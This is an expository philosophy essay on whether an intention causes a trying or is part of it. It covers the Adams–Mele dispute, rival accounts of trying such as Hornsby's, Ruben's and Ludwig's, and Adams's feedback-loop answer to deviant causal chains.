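# Is an intention a cause or a part of trying? The component view of action and the Adams–Mele dispute

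## Intention, trying and the causal theory of action

The philosophy of action studies what people do, as opposed to what merely happens to them, and the beliefs, desires and intentions behind what they do. Trying is one of its standing topics. People often try to open doors, remember names or give up smoking and fail, so trying to do something cannot be the same as doing it. According to PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, there is nothing like a consensus on what trying is or how it relates to agency.

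Between 1990 and 1994, Frederick Adams and Alfred Mele argued in print about the mental state behind an attempt. Adams holds that the intention or desire to do something is part of trying to do it. Mele disagrees, arguing that people can try to do things they have no desire to do. Both positions rest on older theories of intentional action.

### What makes an act an attempt

Suppose Dave throws out a pack of cigarettes. He may be trying to quit smoking, or he may be protesting against the manufacturer, R.J.R. Nabisco, in which case he will keep smoking and only change brands. His behaviour could look the same either way. Adams (1994) gives this example in *Trying, Desire, And Desiring to Try*. He holds that throwing out the pack is part of an attempt to quit only if Dave does it from the right motivation. Adams takes that motivation to be the desire to quit, which in his view helps to motivate,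 guide and constitute the attempt.

In both scenes Dave throws the pack out intentionally, not through a slip or a reflex, so the word "intentionally" does not yet separate the man who is quitting from the protester. To separate them, we can ask under which descriptions an action is intentional, as Elizabeth Anscombe does in *Intention* (1957). In her best-known example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, a man is moving his arms up and down. Asked why, he says he is operating a pump. Asked why again, he says he is pumping water to a house. Asked once more, he says the water is poisoned and he is poisoning the people who live there, because he wants them dead for the sake of world peace. Each answer gives a further description of what he is doing. If he were asked why he was pumping water to the house and replied that he had not been aware of doing so, his action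 would not be intentional under that description.

Donald Davidson, the American philosopher who did most to shape the field after Anscombe, gives the example of someone who flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a burglar. Davidson counts this as one action with three descriptions, and the agent acts intentionally only under the first two.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent intentionally brings about results that he foresees but does not aim at. In Gilbert Harman's example, a sniper fires at the enemy knowing that the shot will give away his presence. Adams and Mele report in *The Role of Intention in Intentional Action* that Harman thinks the sniper alerts the enemy intentionally even if he did not intend to. Adams, writing alone, calls an action unintentional if the agent did not intend it, even if he did it knowingly.

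Dave's act has several descriptions too. He is emptying his pocket, throwing out a pack, and perhaps taking a first step towards quitting. Only the last description depends on his motive, which a bystander cannot tell from the movement.

### Davidson's causal theory

Suppose Dave would like to quit and is also angry with the company. Either motive would make sense of his throwing out the pack, but he may have done it only as a protest. If so, something must make it true that he acted on his anger and not on his wish to quit. Davidson's account of what that is, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), became the starting point for most later work.

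Davidson defends two theses. The first is that explaining an action by the agent's reason means citing a "primary reason", which consists of a desire for some end and a belief that the action would serve it. The second is that the primary reason causes the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. Larry may also want a cream soda and believe he can get one at Gus's. Either desire, with its matching belief, would justify the trip in his eyes, yet he goes for the haircut. According to Davidson, the desire for a haircut and its matching belief cause Larry to go, while the desire for cream soda does not. He challenges philosophers who deny that reasons are causes to explain the difference another way.

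Those philosophers, many of them followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein, argued that wants and intentions cannot cause actions because the two are logically connected. A. I. Melden pointed out that a driver does not count as intentionally signalling a turn unless he wants or intends to signal one, and he followed David Hume in thinking that a cause must be logically independent of its effect. Davidson replied that the logical connection lies in how we describe the mental state and the action. A mark on the skin counts as a sunburn only if exposure to the sun caused it, but the exposure and the burn are still separate things. Likewise, even if Dave's throwing out the pack counts as an attempt to quit only because of the desire behind it, it does not follow from this alone that the desire is part of the attempt.

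Some philosophers still take up Davidson's challenge without appealing to causes. They explain an action by its goal, and identify the reason the agent acted on by asking what the agent would have done in different circumstances. If Mary would have skipped the asparagus had it been unhealthy, but would have eaten it even if it had been bland, then she ate it for her health. Pacherie (2012) observes in *Action*, her survey of the field, that the causal approach is nevertheless dominant, and Adams and Mele both work within it.

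### Why causal theorists added intentions

Davidson first held that acting with a certain intention consists only in the action standing in the right relation to the agent's beliefs and desires. But people also intend things that they have not yet begun and may never do. Someone can intend in March to spend August in Florida, before there is any action for the intention to be related to. Davidson later accepted that intentions are states in their own right.

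Michael Bratman, whose *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) is the standard work on the subject, showed how intentions differ from desires. A person can want clean teeth, believe that clean teeth require a visit to the dentist, and still not go for years because they lack the intention to go. Intending to do something means being settled on doing it, which does not require wanting it more than the alternatives or thinking it better. Someone who finds Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally attractive for a holiday can still settle on Daytona Beach, stop deliberating, and start looking for a hotel.

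The word "intention" has other uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention distinguishes an intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and acting intentionally. All three could apply to Dave, who may have intended since New Year to quit, throws out the pack with the intention of quitting, and throws it out intentionally. Philosophers still disagree about whether the state of intending is anything more than a suitable pair of belief and desire. Adams leaves the question open because he thinks that intending to do something requires the relevant beliefs and desires in any case. This is why his claims about trying sometimes concern intention and sometimes desire.

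Mele's terms for intentions at different distances from the action are now widely used. A distal intention is an intention to do something later, and a proximal intention is an intention to do something now. Pacherie gives them different roles. While an agent has a distal intention, they no longer deliberate about whether to act, but plan the means and coordinate the plan with other plans and with other people. When the time comes, the proximal intention starts the action, guides it and keeps it on course. A distal intention leads to action only by first giving rise to a proximal one. For example, a footnote in Adams and Mele's second joint paper says that if Benny intends today to raise his arm at noon tomorrow, that intention could make him try to raise it now only by some freak causal route.

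Mele's distinction also answers an objection to the early causal theory. The philosopher John Searle describes someone who is thinking about a problem, suddenly gets up and starts pacing the room. He has not deliberated about pacing, yet it is something he does. One can say that he had no distal intention to pace but formed a proximal one at that moment.

With intentions added, the causal theory is roughly that a desire and a belief cause an intention, the intention causes the body to move, and the movement is an intentional action because it was caused this way. The causation must also happen in the right way, since an intention can bring about the intended result by accident, which philosophers call deviant causation.

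### Where in the sequence the action is

Wittgenstein asked what is left over if one subtracts the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise my arm. If my arm goes up because of a muscle spasm, or because someone pulls a string tied to my wrist, I do not raise it. Causal theorists answer that the difference lies in the mental states that cause the movement, but they disagree about which part of the causal sequence is the action. Pacherie sorts their answers into three types. The rows below mark each type on the sequence for raising an arm, which runs from left to right.

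| Which part is the action? | Desire and belief → | Proximal intention to raise the arm → | Brain activity that sets the arm going → | Muscles contract, arm rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early mental event | cause | cause | **the action** | effect of the action |
| The bodily movement | cause | cause | cause | **the action** |
| The process | cause | **part of the action** | **part of the action** | **part of the action** |

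In *Actions* (1980), Jennifer Hornsby gave the answer in the top row. She identifies a person's raising of an arm with the person's trying to raise it, an event early in the sequence that causes the arm to move. In *Trying and Mental Causation*, Timothy Cleveland, a critic of this approach, interprets her as holding that all trying and all action is brain activity. On that reading, a bystander sees only the effects of an action.

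Davidson gives the middle answer, that an action is a bodily movement with the right mental causes. The movement's effects only provide further ways to describe it. "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature," he wrote in 1971.

The remaining answer is that an action is a process, a chain of events together with the causal links between them, and that it includes at least a large portion of the sequence. Searle, who defends this position, divides an action into a mental component, the intention, and a bodily one, the movement. In *Desiring to Try*, Mele (1994) names Fred Dretske as another defender of a view of this sort. Adams's component view is of the same kind. He applies it to trying, which he takes to consist of components, one of which causes another.

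All three camps can accept the same chain of causes, but the choice between them affects what an intention can explain. If raising an arm is the arm's movement, the intention is separate from the action and can cause it, as a match causes a fire. If raising an arm is the whole process, the intention is part of the action and causes only the rest of the process.

Some philosophers reject Wittgenstein's subtraction as misleading because they think an action has no simpler parts from which a theorist could reconstruct it. Adams and Mele do not share this doubt.

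### Trying without effort

Adams maintains that every intentional doing requires a trying, and he cites Hornsby for the same view. Ludwig, in *Let me go and try*, calls this the Ubiquity Thesis and explains that it covers even effortless actions, such as moving a finger. If the thesis is true, a theory of trying applies to every intentional action, not only to difficult ones.

The claim that every intentional action involves trying sounds wrong at first. Wittgenstein wrote, "When I raise my arm I do not usually try to raise it." People tend to speak of trying when an action is difficult or its success is in doubt, and some philosophers conclude that trying requires difficulty or doubt. Davidson held the related view that the simplest actions, such as moving one's hand, are things one just does, since nothing can stand in the way.

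Davidson was mistaken here, as Ludwig shows with several ordinary cases. Someone can try to raise an arm while another person holds it down. Someone who crosses his hands and interlaces his fingers may try to move the finger that a friend points to, but move the matching finger of the other hand instead. The most influential case in the literature is paralysis. A patient who does not know that his arm is paralysed sets out to raise it, and it does not move. When he finds out why, he insists that he at least tried. He seems to have done just what a healthy person does up to the point where his nerves fail, so, the argument goes, the healthy person also tries, and succeeds.

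This argument is good but not conclusive. Ludwig notes that some philosophers question whether a paralysed person can try to move at all. A defender of the difficulty condition can also grant that the patient tried, because there was an obstacle, but deny that this tells us anything about people who face none. The defender then has to accept the odd consequence that whether someone tried can depend on the state of his nerves, even when he knows nothing about it.

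Nobody says "she tried to sign her name" of a woman who has signed it without trouble. The blog post *Are you trying?* fairly demands that a theorist who departs from common speech explain why common speech misleads. Defenders of the thesis take their explanation from Paul Grice, a British philosopher of language, who distinguished what a sentence means from what a speaker conveys by choosing to say it. Cleveland, who grants the thesis for the sake of argument, gives the example of someone who eats a whole pizza and reports eating half. The report is misleading but true, since nobody can eat the whole without eating half. Similarly, "he tried" may suggest a struggle or a failure, because a speaker who knew that he had succeeded easily would normally have said so.

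Grice also had a test for distinguishing such suggestions from meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) describes how he used it against J. L. Austin, who thought that one can correctly say "it looks to me as if I see something red" only where there is reason to doubt or deny that one does. Grice replied that the speaker can add "I do not mean to imply that there is any reason to doubt it" without contradiction, which would not be possible if the suggestion of doubt were part of the sentence's meaning. "He tried to raise his arm, and I don't mean that it gave him any trouble" passes the same test, because it is strange but not contradictory.

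Grice's distinction answers only the objection that it sounds odd to speak of trying. The pizza example works because a whole pizza plainly contains half a pizza, but whether every intentional action similarly contains a trying is the point in dispute. The argument that it does has to come from examples like the paralysed arm.

### The exchange between Adams and Mele

Adams and Mele collaborated during the years of their dispute, and Mele later remarked that their second joint paper avoids one of the points on which they disagreed.

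- **1989.** Adams and Mele publish "The Role of Intention in Intentional Action", on what intentions do in intentional action. Their long-range ambition is a single model of goal-directed behaviour that, with modifications, fits different types of systems.
- **1990.** Mele publishes "He Wants to Try", a paper of three pages in the journal *Analysis*.
- **1991.** Adams answers in *Analysis* with "He Doesn't Really Want to Try".
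- **1991.** Mele replies in the same volume with "He Wants to Try Again: A Rejoinder".
- **1992.** Adams and Mele, in *The Intention/Volition Debate*, take up the question of whether willing is anything distinct from intending and trying.
- **December 1994.** The Canadian Journal of Philosophy (1994) prints three papers in a row: Adams's "Trying, Desire, and Desiring to Try", Mele's "Desiring to Try: Reply to Adams", and Adams's closing response, "Of Epicycles and Elegance".

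## What kind of thing a trying is

An intention can be part of a trying only if tryings have parts, and philosophers disagree about whether they do. Some take a trying to be an event in the mind or brain. Others identify it with a bodily action, or with a process that starts in the brain and runs outwards. Still others deny that there are any tryings, although they agree that people try to do things all the time.

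Two cases are useful for comparing these answers. In the first, Alice wants to get into a room. She turns the knob and pushes, but the door is stuck. She has tried to open it, and a bystander could have watched her try.

The other case, which philosophers call Landry's patient after the doctor involved, comes from William James's *The Principles of Psychology*. The patient has no feeling in one arm, so he cannot tell where it is or whether it is moving unless he looks. Someone closes the patient's eyes, holds the arm still and tells him to raise his hand to his head. In James's description, which the philosopher Jing Zhu quotes, when the patient looks, he is astonished that his arm never moved.

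David-Hillel Ruben notes in *The Physical Action Theory of Trying* (2015) that some muscles still contract in such a patient, whereas in total paralysis there is only activity in the brain. Total paralysis is therefore a better example of someone trying but performing no action at all. Ludwig imagines an injection of succinylcholine, a drug that stops nerve impulses from reaching the muscles. Philosophers usually call such a case "naked trying".

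Ruben infers from the patient's astonishment that he really did try. An intention alone would not explain the astonishment, because people often intend to do something at once, fail to start through weakness of will or inertia, and are not astonished that nothing has happened. One could reply that the patient only believes, falsely, that he tried. Ruben thinks nobody can be mistaken about this, though he does not argue for it there. He challenges anyone who disagrees to explain how a rational person could make this mistake. O'Shaughnessy, a philosopher of the will, held a similar view, that people have the same relation to their own bodily tryings as to their sensations. Cleveland's dissertation, *Acting, Willing and Trying*, disputes it.

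The inference does not require infallibility, because the patient's having tried explains his astonishment better than an unexplained error would. Clinical reports also support the inference. Ruben quotes a patient from a 1982 study of paralysis who could not move his fingers but said, "I knew what I was trying to do". He added that he felt no effort in trying, so trying is not the same as a feeling of effort.

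### Trying as an inner act of will

A volition is an act of will that is supposed to come between a person's state of mind and the movement of the body. According to Zhu's *Intention and Volition* (2004), accounts of voluntary behaviour have drawn on this idea since at least Aquinas. The idea is appealing because, as Cleveland explains, someone can believe that he should act, want to act and even intend to act, and still not move, so something more seems necessary to make the body move.

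Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea of volitions, or acts of will, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Believers in volitions thought that people are conscious of them, so Ryle asked how many a person performs in reciting "Little Miss Muffet" backwards, a question nobody can answer. The theory fell out of favour, and interest in it revived only in the 1970s.

Trying offered a way to avoid Ryle's question. Hornsby remarked that "try" is an ordinary word and that people do sometimes try to act, whereas "volition" is a theorist's term. If every intentional action involves a trying, and the paralysed patient's trying is something inner, then it is tempting to conclude that the same inner thing is present whenever anyone acts. In 1973 O'Shaughnessy called trying the mental "pineal gland", after the organ Descartes thought linked mind and body. Cleveland reports that O'Shaughnessy counts the bodily movement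 as part of the trying, while Hornsby confines the trying to the brain.

Pietroski (1998), in *Actions, Adjuncts, and Agency*, defends Hornsby's position with two examples about Nora. In one, she tries to clench her fist while someone holds her hand open. Her muscles contract, but her hand stays open. Pietroski holds that she has made the same contribution as when she succeeds. If her action when she succeeds were the closing of the fist, she would have performed a different kind of action when she failed, and he finds this hard to believe.

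The other example concerns the order of events. Nora wants to show off the muscles in her forearm and knows that they contract when she clenches her fist, so she clenches it. This is one action, which we can describe as clenching her fist or as contracting her muscles. But the contraction comes before the closing of the fist and causes it. If her action were the closing, her action of contracting her muscles would come after they had contracted. Pietroski avoids this result by placing the action at the beginning. Nora's trying causes the contraction, which causes the fist to close.

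On this view, Alice's trying to open the door takes place in her head, and the turning of the knob is one of its effects. It can account for Landry's patient, whose trying occurs without its usual effects. Pietroski also allows for longer events. Had the door opened, "Alice's opening of the door" could refer to a complex event that starts with her trying and ends with the door's opening. Her intention would not be part of this event, because Pietroski says that an agent's reasons cause her trying. Treating trying as an inner act of will therefore fits the causal view.

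The fist example does not show that a trying is an event in the brain. Nora's muscles contract on both days, so a critic could say that she contributes the contraction each time. Only paralysis removes the contraction as well, and Pietroski is cautious about that case. He suggests that perhaps only tryings with some further effect are actions, or even that an event without any such effect is not a genuine trying.

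Cleveland objects more broadly that citing brain activity does not show that there are acts of will, because although everyone agrees that it causes our movements, it causes involuntary ones too. In a case like Alice's, he sees no reason to say that "trying" refers to something in her brain when she is visibly pushing at a door.

Ludwig objects that he finds in himself no intentions to perform acts of will, although people generally know what they intend. He also asks why we should need such acts to move our bodies if we can perform an act of will without first performing another. We would still be agents if forming an intention started a movement and then steered it with the help of the senses. This seems to me the best reason for doubting that trying is a separate act of will, though it leaves open whether something inner happens when the patient tries.

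### Trying as physical action

Cleveland holds that to try is to act. When a baseball runner tries to steal second base, his trying consists of running there. George Wilson roughly agrees that trying to do something means performing an action that one directs at getting it done. Alice's action is easy to name, since she turns the knob and pushes.

Before attacking the theory, Ruben states it more exactly as the claim that each particular trying is identical with the particular physical action by which the person tries. Trying to open a door is not identical with any one kind of action, because people can try to open a door in many ways.

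His main example is a man who tries to stop a flood. To succeed, the man must start a pump, lower a barrier and close a sluice, and none of these has any effect without the others. He tries once but performs three actions. His trying cannot be identical with each of the three, because they would then be identical with each other, and lowering a barrier is not closing a sluice. There is also no reason to identify his trying with one of the actions rather than another.

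A defender who divides the trying into stretches of time cannot always match each stretch with one action, because the man can lower the barrier with one hand while he closes the sluice with the other. Alice also performs two actions at once if she keeps the knob turned with her left hand and pushes with her right.

The defender might then say that the trying is the sum of the actions. Ruben replies that adding or removing a part makes a different sum, but not necessarily a different attempt. Two people can disagree about whether Edmund Hillary forged a route through the Khumbu Icefall when he tried to climb Everest, yet still be arguing about the same attempt. Ruben admits that intuitions differ on this point, so he adds an argument about order. If the barrier works only when the man lowers it before he closes the sluice, the order of his actions matters to what he is trying to do, but a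 sum has the same parts in any order.

Landry's patient raises a different problem. When someone fails to lower the barrier, a defender can identify his trying with something simpler he did, such as turning a handle or at least moving his hand. The paralysed patient made no such movement. Wilson and Cleveland answer that his action was some activity in his brain, which he intended to make his arm rise, though he need not have known what the activity was.

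Ruben rejects this answer. He sees no grounds for thinking that the patient intends to do something to his brain, rather than to raise his arm. He also denies that every internal event necessary for acting is something the person does. People do many things without meaning to, but such cases do not answer Ruben's objection. When someone turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar counts as something he did only because he intentionally turned on the light. The paralysed patient does nothing intentionally that could make the firing of his nerve cells something he did in the same way.

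I think Ruben is right about the patient, so the physical action theory fails as a general account, even though it suits the stuck door. Cleveland's version would also remove the dispute between Adams and Mele. He holds that the activity is part of what the intention with which someone acts is about, not an effect of that intention, and that when we mention the intention we are interpreting the behaviour by its purpose.

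### Adams and Mele's process

In *The Intention/Volition Debate* (1992), Adams and Mele argue that theorists of action can do without volitions, or acts of will, because intention, trying and feedback (information about how an action is going) can together fill the main roles philosophers have given them. Carl Ginet, for example, who believes in volitions, requires that a volition cause the body's exertion through a standing mechanism which ensures that the exertion matches the volition. Adams and Mele reply that if this requirement succeeds, one can state it just as well with a proximal intention in place of the volition.

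On their view, as Ludwig describes it, a trying is a process that sometimes extends to the movements of the body, and perhaps beyond it. When the agent succeeds, the trying is identical with the action it aims at. Alice's trying extends through her arms to the knob and ends at the door, which will not move. If the door had opened, her trying to open it would have been her opening it. In the paralysed patient, the process ends before it reaches the muscles.

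This view can accommodate both cases without inventing an extra act or treating brain activity as something the patient performs. It also helps with the flood, because one process can include starting a pump and closing a sluice in a particular order. Ruben objects that we have no ordinary idea of a trying whose parts are the actions by which a person tries. But his own example counts against this, because the two people arguing about Hillary disagree about whether the attempt, in Ruben's words, "included" the route through the icefall, and everyone understands them.

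Ruben's later paper, *Reply to 'attempts'* (2022), raises a further difficulty for views of this kind. If some tryings are actions, he cannot see how others could fail to be, given that "try" has the same meaning in every case. But a word with one meaning can apply to processes that go further in some cases than in others. "Journey" means the same thing whether a journey reaches its destination or ends at the first station. Likewise, the patient's trying may stop too early to count as an action, while Alice's does not.

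In *Attempts*, a book mainly about criminal law, Gideon Yaffe specifies how short such a process can be. As Ruben reconstructs his view, a person tries to do something if his intention to do it causes some event on the path that leads, or would have led, to the action. In a paralysed patient this event may be the release of acetylcholine, the chemical nerves use to signal to muscles. An intention that causes nothing on that path is not yet a trying, which fits Ruben's point that merely intending to move would not have left the patient astonished.

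Of the accounts that treat tryings as things, the process view most clearly leaves room for the component view, because the intention could be the first stage of the process. The intention could also come just before the process and cause it. The examples of the stuck door and the anaesthetised arm can't settle the question, because the two accounts describe the same events in the same order and differ only over where the trying begins.

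### Ludwig's deflationary account

Ludwig thinks it is a mistake to ask what sort of thing a trying is. He starts with the sentence "I tried to open the door", which leaves open whether I opened it. The sentence does imply that I did something, that I intended to open the door, and that I did the thing in pursuit of that intention. He proposes that it means no more than this, so "x tried to A" is short for "x did something with the intention of A-ing".

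The words "did something" stand in for a more specific verb, which varies from case to case. In Alice's case, we can replace them with "turned the knob and pushed." On this account, asking which event was her trying is like asking which event was her doing something. Talk of trying is useful because it lets us say what she was aiming at without implying that she achieved it.

Ludwig finds support for this in grammar. English speakers can talk about someone's "violent opening of the door" and count his "openings of the door", but they cannot talk about his "violent trying to open the door" or count his "tryings to open the door". If "trying" named a type of event, they should be able to do both. But English also has the noun "attempt", and we can say that Alice made three violent attempts to open the door, which weakens this evidence. Ludwig could answer that the attempts are her pushes, which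 we describe by their aim.

Ludwig reads the word "with" in his formula narrowly. Someone who buys a can of paint with the intention of painting his house is not yet trying to paint it, so Ludwig counts only steps that belong to the process the intention is about. Painting a house includes moving the paint from the can to the wall, but not bringing the can home from the shop.

Ludwig also leaves open whether trying requires some real connection between what a person does and what he aims at, and he is willing to add this requirement if it does. Suppose a man flaps his arms in front of a door because yesterday he saw someone else do this just before the door opened. He will sincerely say he is trying to open it, but an onlooker may think his flapping has nothing to do with an attempt to open a door.

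If trying to do something entails intending to do it, then people who try to do what they believe impossible must also intend to do it. Ludwig accepts this consequence of the account. The account also leads him to deny that anyone can try to try, whereas Holguín and Lederman (2022) argue in *Trying without fail* that everyone who tries to do something also tries to try to do it.

Landry's patient looks like a counterexample because, if he is paralysed, it is unclear what he did with the intention of raising his arm. Ludwig, who does not believe in acts of will, denies that the patient did anything intentionally. A similar case is someone who has seen a friend wiggle his ears and tries to do the same, but has no idea which muscles to use and gets no result.

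His solution is that the verb "do" covers more than actions. A person can answer "What were you doing?" with "sleeping", "falling down" or "getting sunburned". The missing verb in "x did something" can therefore stand for a process that is not an action, if that process serves the person's purpose. The patient has an intention to raise his arm, he recognises that now is the time, and the intention starts to take effect, guided by its content. This process is what he did with the intention of raising his arm. Forming the intention would not have been enough, since there can be a gap between forming an intention and setting it in motion.

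One difficulty with this solution is that Ludwig offers an account of what people mean by "tried" but concedes that ordinary language may have no exact expression for the connection he has in mind.

Another possible objection is that Ludwig has only renamed the inner event. If an intention starts to take effect whenever someone tries, that start could itself be the trying. Ludwig answers with the example of a person who moves a finger to flip a switch and light a room. When the person's intention to move the finger starts to take effect, that counts as trying to move the finger, but not as trying to flip the switch or light the room. This is a good reason to deny that every trying is the same kind of inner event. It does not show that there are no tryings, because Adams and Mele could say that trying to light the room is a longer process than trying to move a finger.

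### Ruben's conditional account

Ruben (2016), in *A conditional theory of trying*, does without tryings in another way. On his analysis, "P tries to A" means roughly that P would do A intentionally if he had the necessary skill and nothing prevented him. Alice counts as having tried to open the door because she would have opened it intentionally if it had not been stuck. The patient counts as having tried to raise his arm because he would have raised it if his nerves had been working and nobody had been holding it. The analysis does not mention tryings, so Ruben does not need to say where they are or what causes them.

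Ruben has to resist a well-known argument for the existence of events. Davidson analysed "he opened the door suddenly" as meaning that there was an opening of the door and that it was sudden. If "he tried to open the door suddenly" can be analysed the same way, then there are sudden tryings. Ruben had already rejected this step in *Trying in some way* (2013). Jonathan Payton defended it against him in 2021, and Ruben replied in 2022, discussing two of Payton's examples.

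One argument is about seeing. Suppose that Charlie and David both saw Alice try to kiss Beth. Payton concludes that they saw an event, her trying, and not just Alice, because someone under the table who saw only her feet would have seen Alice without seeing her try to kiss anyone. Ruben answers that they saw an action, such as her leaning forward, which she believed would lead to the kiss. He argues that the verb "see" implies an action, since without one there would have been nothing to see.

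Payton's other example is "Alice tried to open the door noisily". This can mean that she was trying to make the opening noisy, but it can also mean that she made a noise in trying. The conditional does not capture the second meaning, because a door that would have opened quietly may still rattle while it is stuck. Ruben replies that something she did as a means of opening the door was noisy, such as turning the key. Payton anticipates this reply and asks why that noisy action is not then her attempt. He also argues that the reply rules out trying without acting. Ruben answers that "noisily" introduces an action that "tried" does not, so only someone who acts can try noisily.

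These replies are consistent, but they have to change with the adverb. If the paralysed patient tried quickly to raise his arm, Ruben suggests that "quickly" refers to the short time between the request and the patient's false belief that he is raising it. He grants Payton that this will not work in every case, and lets the context determine which two events matter. It would be simpler to say that there was a single event of trying, and that it was quick. Ruben prefers his own account because it requires fewer kinds of thing, but it makes his analyses of what we say more complicated.

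Helen Steward objects that Ruben has the order of explanation backwards. It seems more natural to say that the patient would have raised his arm because he was trying to. Ruben replies that many truths have nothing in particular that makes them true, and that statements about what would have happened may be among them. I find Steward's objection stronger. Another man might intend to raise his arm now but never get started. Ruben needs his conditional to be true of the patient and not of this man, and it is hard to believe that the difference does not depend on anything that happened in them. Ruben accepts that something goes on in the brain of anyone who tries, but he regards this as a fact about human beings and not as part of what trying is. Ludwig claims that his own account explains why such conditionals are true, and adds that almost any account of trying would.

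### If there are no tryings

The component view and the causal view, as Adams and Mele state them, both depend on there being such things as tryings. If Ludwig or Ruben is right, there are none, so an intention can be neither part of a trying nor a cause of one.

The disagreement would survive in another form. Ludwig's formula still contains an agent who does something with an intention, which he explains as doing it under the guidance of the intention and for the purpose of carrying it out. This leaves open whether the intention is part of what the agent does or only causes it. We can ask this about Alice, who pushes the door with the intention of opening it, and about the patient, whose intention started to take effect but got no further than his nerves. Mele's claim that people can try to do what they have no desire to do also has a counterpart, since someone can push a door with the intention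 of opening it and not want it to open.

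## How an intention guides an action

Adams and Mele agree about what an intention does while a person is acting, though they disagree about whether it is part of trying. They set out this account in a joint 1989 paper, and both rely on it in their later dispute, where Adams uses it to argue that desire is part of trying.

The account comes from cybernetics, the study of how animals and machines use feedback to control what they do. Adams and Mele think that philosophers gave up on cybernetic models of purpose too early, when they had trouble explaining how a control system could have states that are about anything.

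### The feedback loop

On their model, an intention starts an action, sustains it, guides it, and stops when the agent reaches the goal. Suppose a man intends to carry a brimming cup of tea to a table across the room without spilling any.

1. His intention sets him walking. It also supplies the goal, which is to have the cup on the table and the tea still in it.
2. His movements have effects that he can perceive. He sees the tea slide towards the rim and feels the cup tilt.
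3. This information feeds into a comparison with the intention. Tea that is about to spill does not fit the goal.
4. The mismatch produces a correction, so he slows down and levels his hand. That changes what he sees and feels, and the loop returns to the second step.
5. When the cup is on the table there is nothing left to correct, and he lets go of it.

The intention directly guides only the man's bodily movements, and those movements keep the tea in the cup. According to Adams and Mele, perception rather than the intention monitors the results, while the intention provides what the perceived results must match. The intention also has to last as long as the guidance does. If the man gives up his plan halfway across the room, a tilting cup no longer conflicts with anything he intends.

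Engineers call this kind of feedback negative, or closed-loop, because information about the result returns and reduces the error. Adams and Mele distinguish it from open-loop feedback, in which the nervous system makes a copy of the command it sends to the muscles. The copy is available sooner, but it contains information about the command, not about what the arm then does.

### The man with the vase

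Another man intends to drop a precious vase. The intention unnerves him so much that he starts to shake, which makes him drop the vase and break it. Adams (1989), in *Tertiary Waywardness Tamed*, uses this case to show what is wrong with a simple causal theory. The man's intention to drop the vase caused him to drop it. If that were enough, he would have broken the vase intentionally, and it seems clear that he did not.

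Adams adds that the man could not have avoided dropping the vase even if he had changed his mind. The man with the tea could have turned round at any point and taken the cup back to the kitchen.

Causal theorists must therefore explain what it is for an intention to cause an action in the right way. Some philosophers think they never will. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, quotes Timothy Williamson, who writes that the causal theory "succumbed to the problem of deviant causal chains".

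### Where the chain can go wrong

Myles Brand, whose work Adams starts from, identified two places where a causal chain can become deviant. In the vase case, it becomes deviant between the intention and the movement. Brand calls this antecedential waywardness. To exclude it, he requires that the intention cause the movement directly, with nothing such as an attack of nerves in between.

Things can also go wrong after the movement. Brand calls this consequential waywardness. Suppose a man aims at a burglar and shoots wide, but the bullet glances off a lamp post and hits the burglar anyway. Brand's remedy is that an intention contains a plan, and an action is intentional only if things go according to that plan. On this view, the man did not hit the burglar intentionally, because his plan did not include the bullet glancing off the lamp post.

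Mele then described a case, which he called tertiary waywardness, in which something goes wrong before the agent forms the intention. Fred is taking a multiple-choice test. He circles the letters of the answers he is sure of on the question sheet, meaning to copy them onto the answer sheet later. At question 45 he is confident that the answer is "bee", which is option *a*, but he accidentally circles *b*, which happens to be the correct answer. Later he sees the circled *b* and fills in the space under *b*, intending to give the right answer.

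Fred gives the right answer, as he intended, but only by luck. Neither of Brand's remedies excludes this case, because nothing comes between Fred's intention and the movement of his pencil, and Fred follows his plan, which by the time he fills in the answer sheet is only to copy the circled letter.

### Adams's solution

Adams does not add a third remedy. He argues that deviance is always a loss of control, and proposes that a person does A intentionally just in case three conditions hold:

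- The person intends to do A.
- A feedback loop controls and monitors the bodily movements directed at A. The movements provide new information, which enters into a comparison with the intention, and corrections follow.
- The bodily movements that result in A causally depend on this feedback process.

The loop must also stay unbroken until the person has finished the bodily movements that make up his part in the action.

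The man with the vase fails the third condition. His nervousness was enough to make him drop it, regardless of what he intended by then or what he could see or feel of his hands. He had no false beliefs about what was happening, so his beliefs are not the problem.

Fred's case is more complicated because he does so much intentionally. Adams grants that Fred intentionally circles *b* and intentionally copies it. But Fred does not intentionally answer question 45 correctly, because that depended on an earlier step he did not complete, circling the letter next to the word "bee". Normally he would have noticed and corrected the mistake, but he had confused the word with the letter that sounds like it, so when he saw a circled *b*, he thought he had succeeded.

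Adams lists several ways to break a feedback loop. One can hold a person's arm so that he cannot act, blindfold or anaesthetise him so that he cannot tell whether he has acted, or misinform him about what he has done. Landry's patient could neither act nor tell whether he had acted, but he still tried to raise his hand. An unbroken loop therefore cannot be necessary for trying, even if it is necessary for acting intentionally.

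Like Brand's treatment of the burglar, the solution to Fred's case depends largely on the content of the plan, here on how Adams describes Fred's goal. If the goal at question 45 was simply to circle the right answer, the loop had no error to detect, since *b* was right. There was an error only because Fred meant to find the right answer by circling the letter next to "bee".

The burglar case is harder for Adams because his conditions concern bodily movements, and the bullet hits the lamp post after those movements end. He could say that the man, like Fred, missed a sub-goal, because he failed to point the gun at the burglar. But suppose the man aims perfectly, one lamp post deflects the bullet and another sends it back on course. In that case, he fully controlled his movements throughout. Adams says he can adapt the model to other forms of deviance, but these three conditions do not exclude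 this one.

### Searle's self-referring intentions

Searle had offered a different solution, based on the fact that someone can intend to weigh 160 pounds by Christmas, and succeed, without performing an intentional action of weighing 160 pounds. As *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality* explains, he concluded that an intention must bring about, in a special way, what it represents, and that this way is special partly because intentions refer to themselves. When I intend to raise my arm, I intend that my arm go up as a result of this very intention.

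Searle also distinguishes two kinds of intention. McDowell (2011) illustrates them with a woman on a kerb who has a prior intention to cross the street when the light turns green. When the light changes, this prior intention begins to generate "intentions in action", whose objects are the movements of her legs. With this distinction, Searle can say that the man's prior intention in the vase case made him shake without generating any intention in action to open his fingers.

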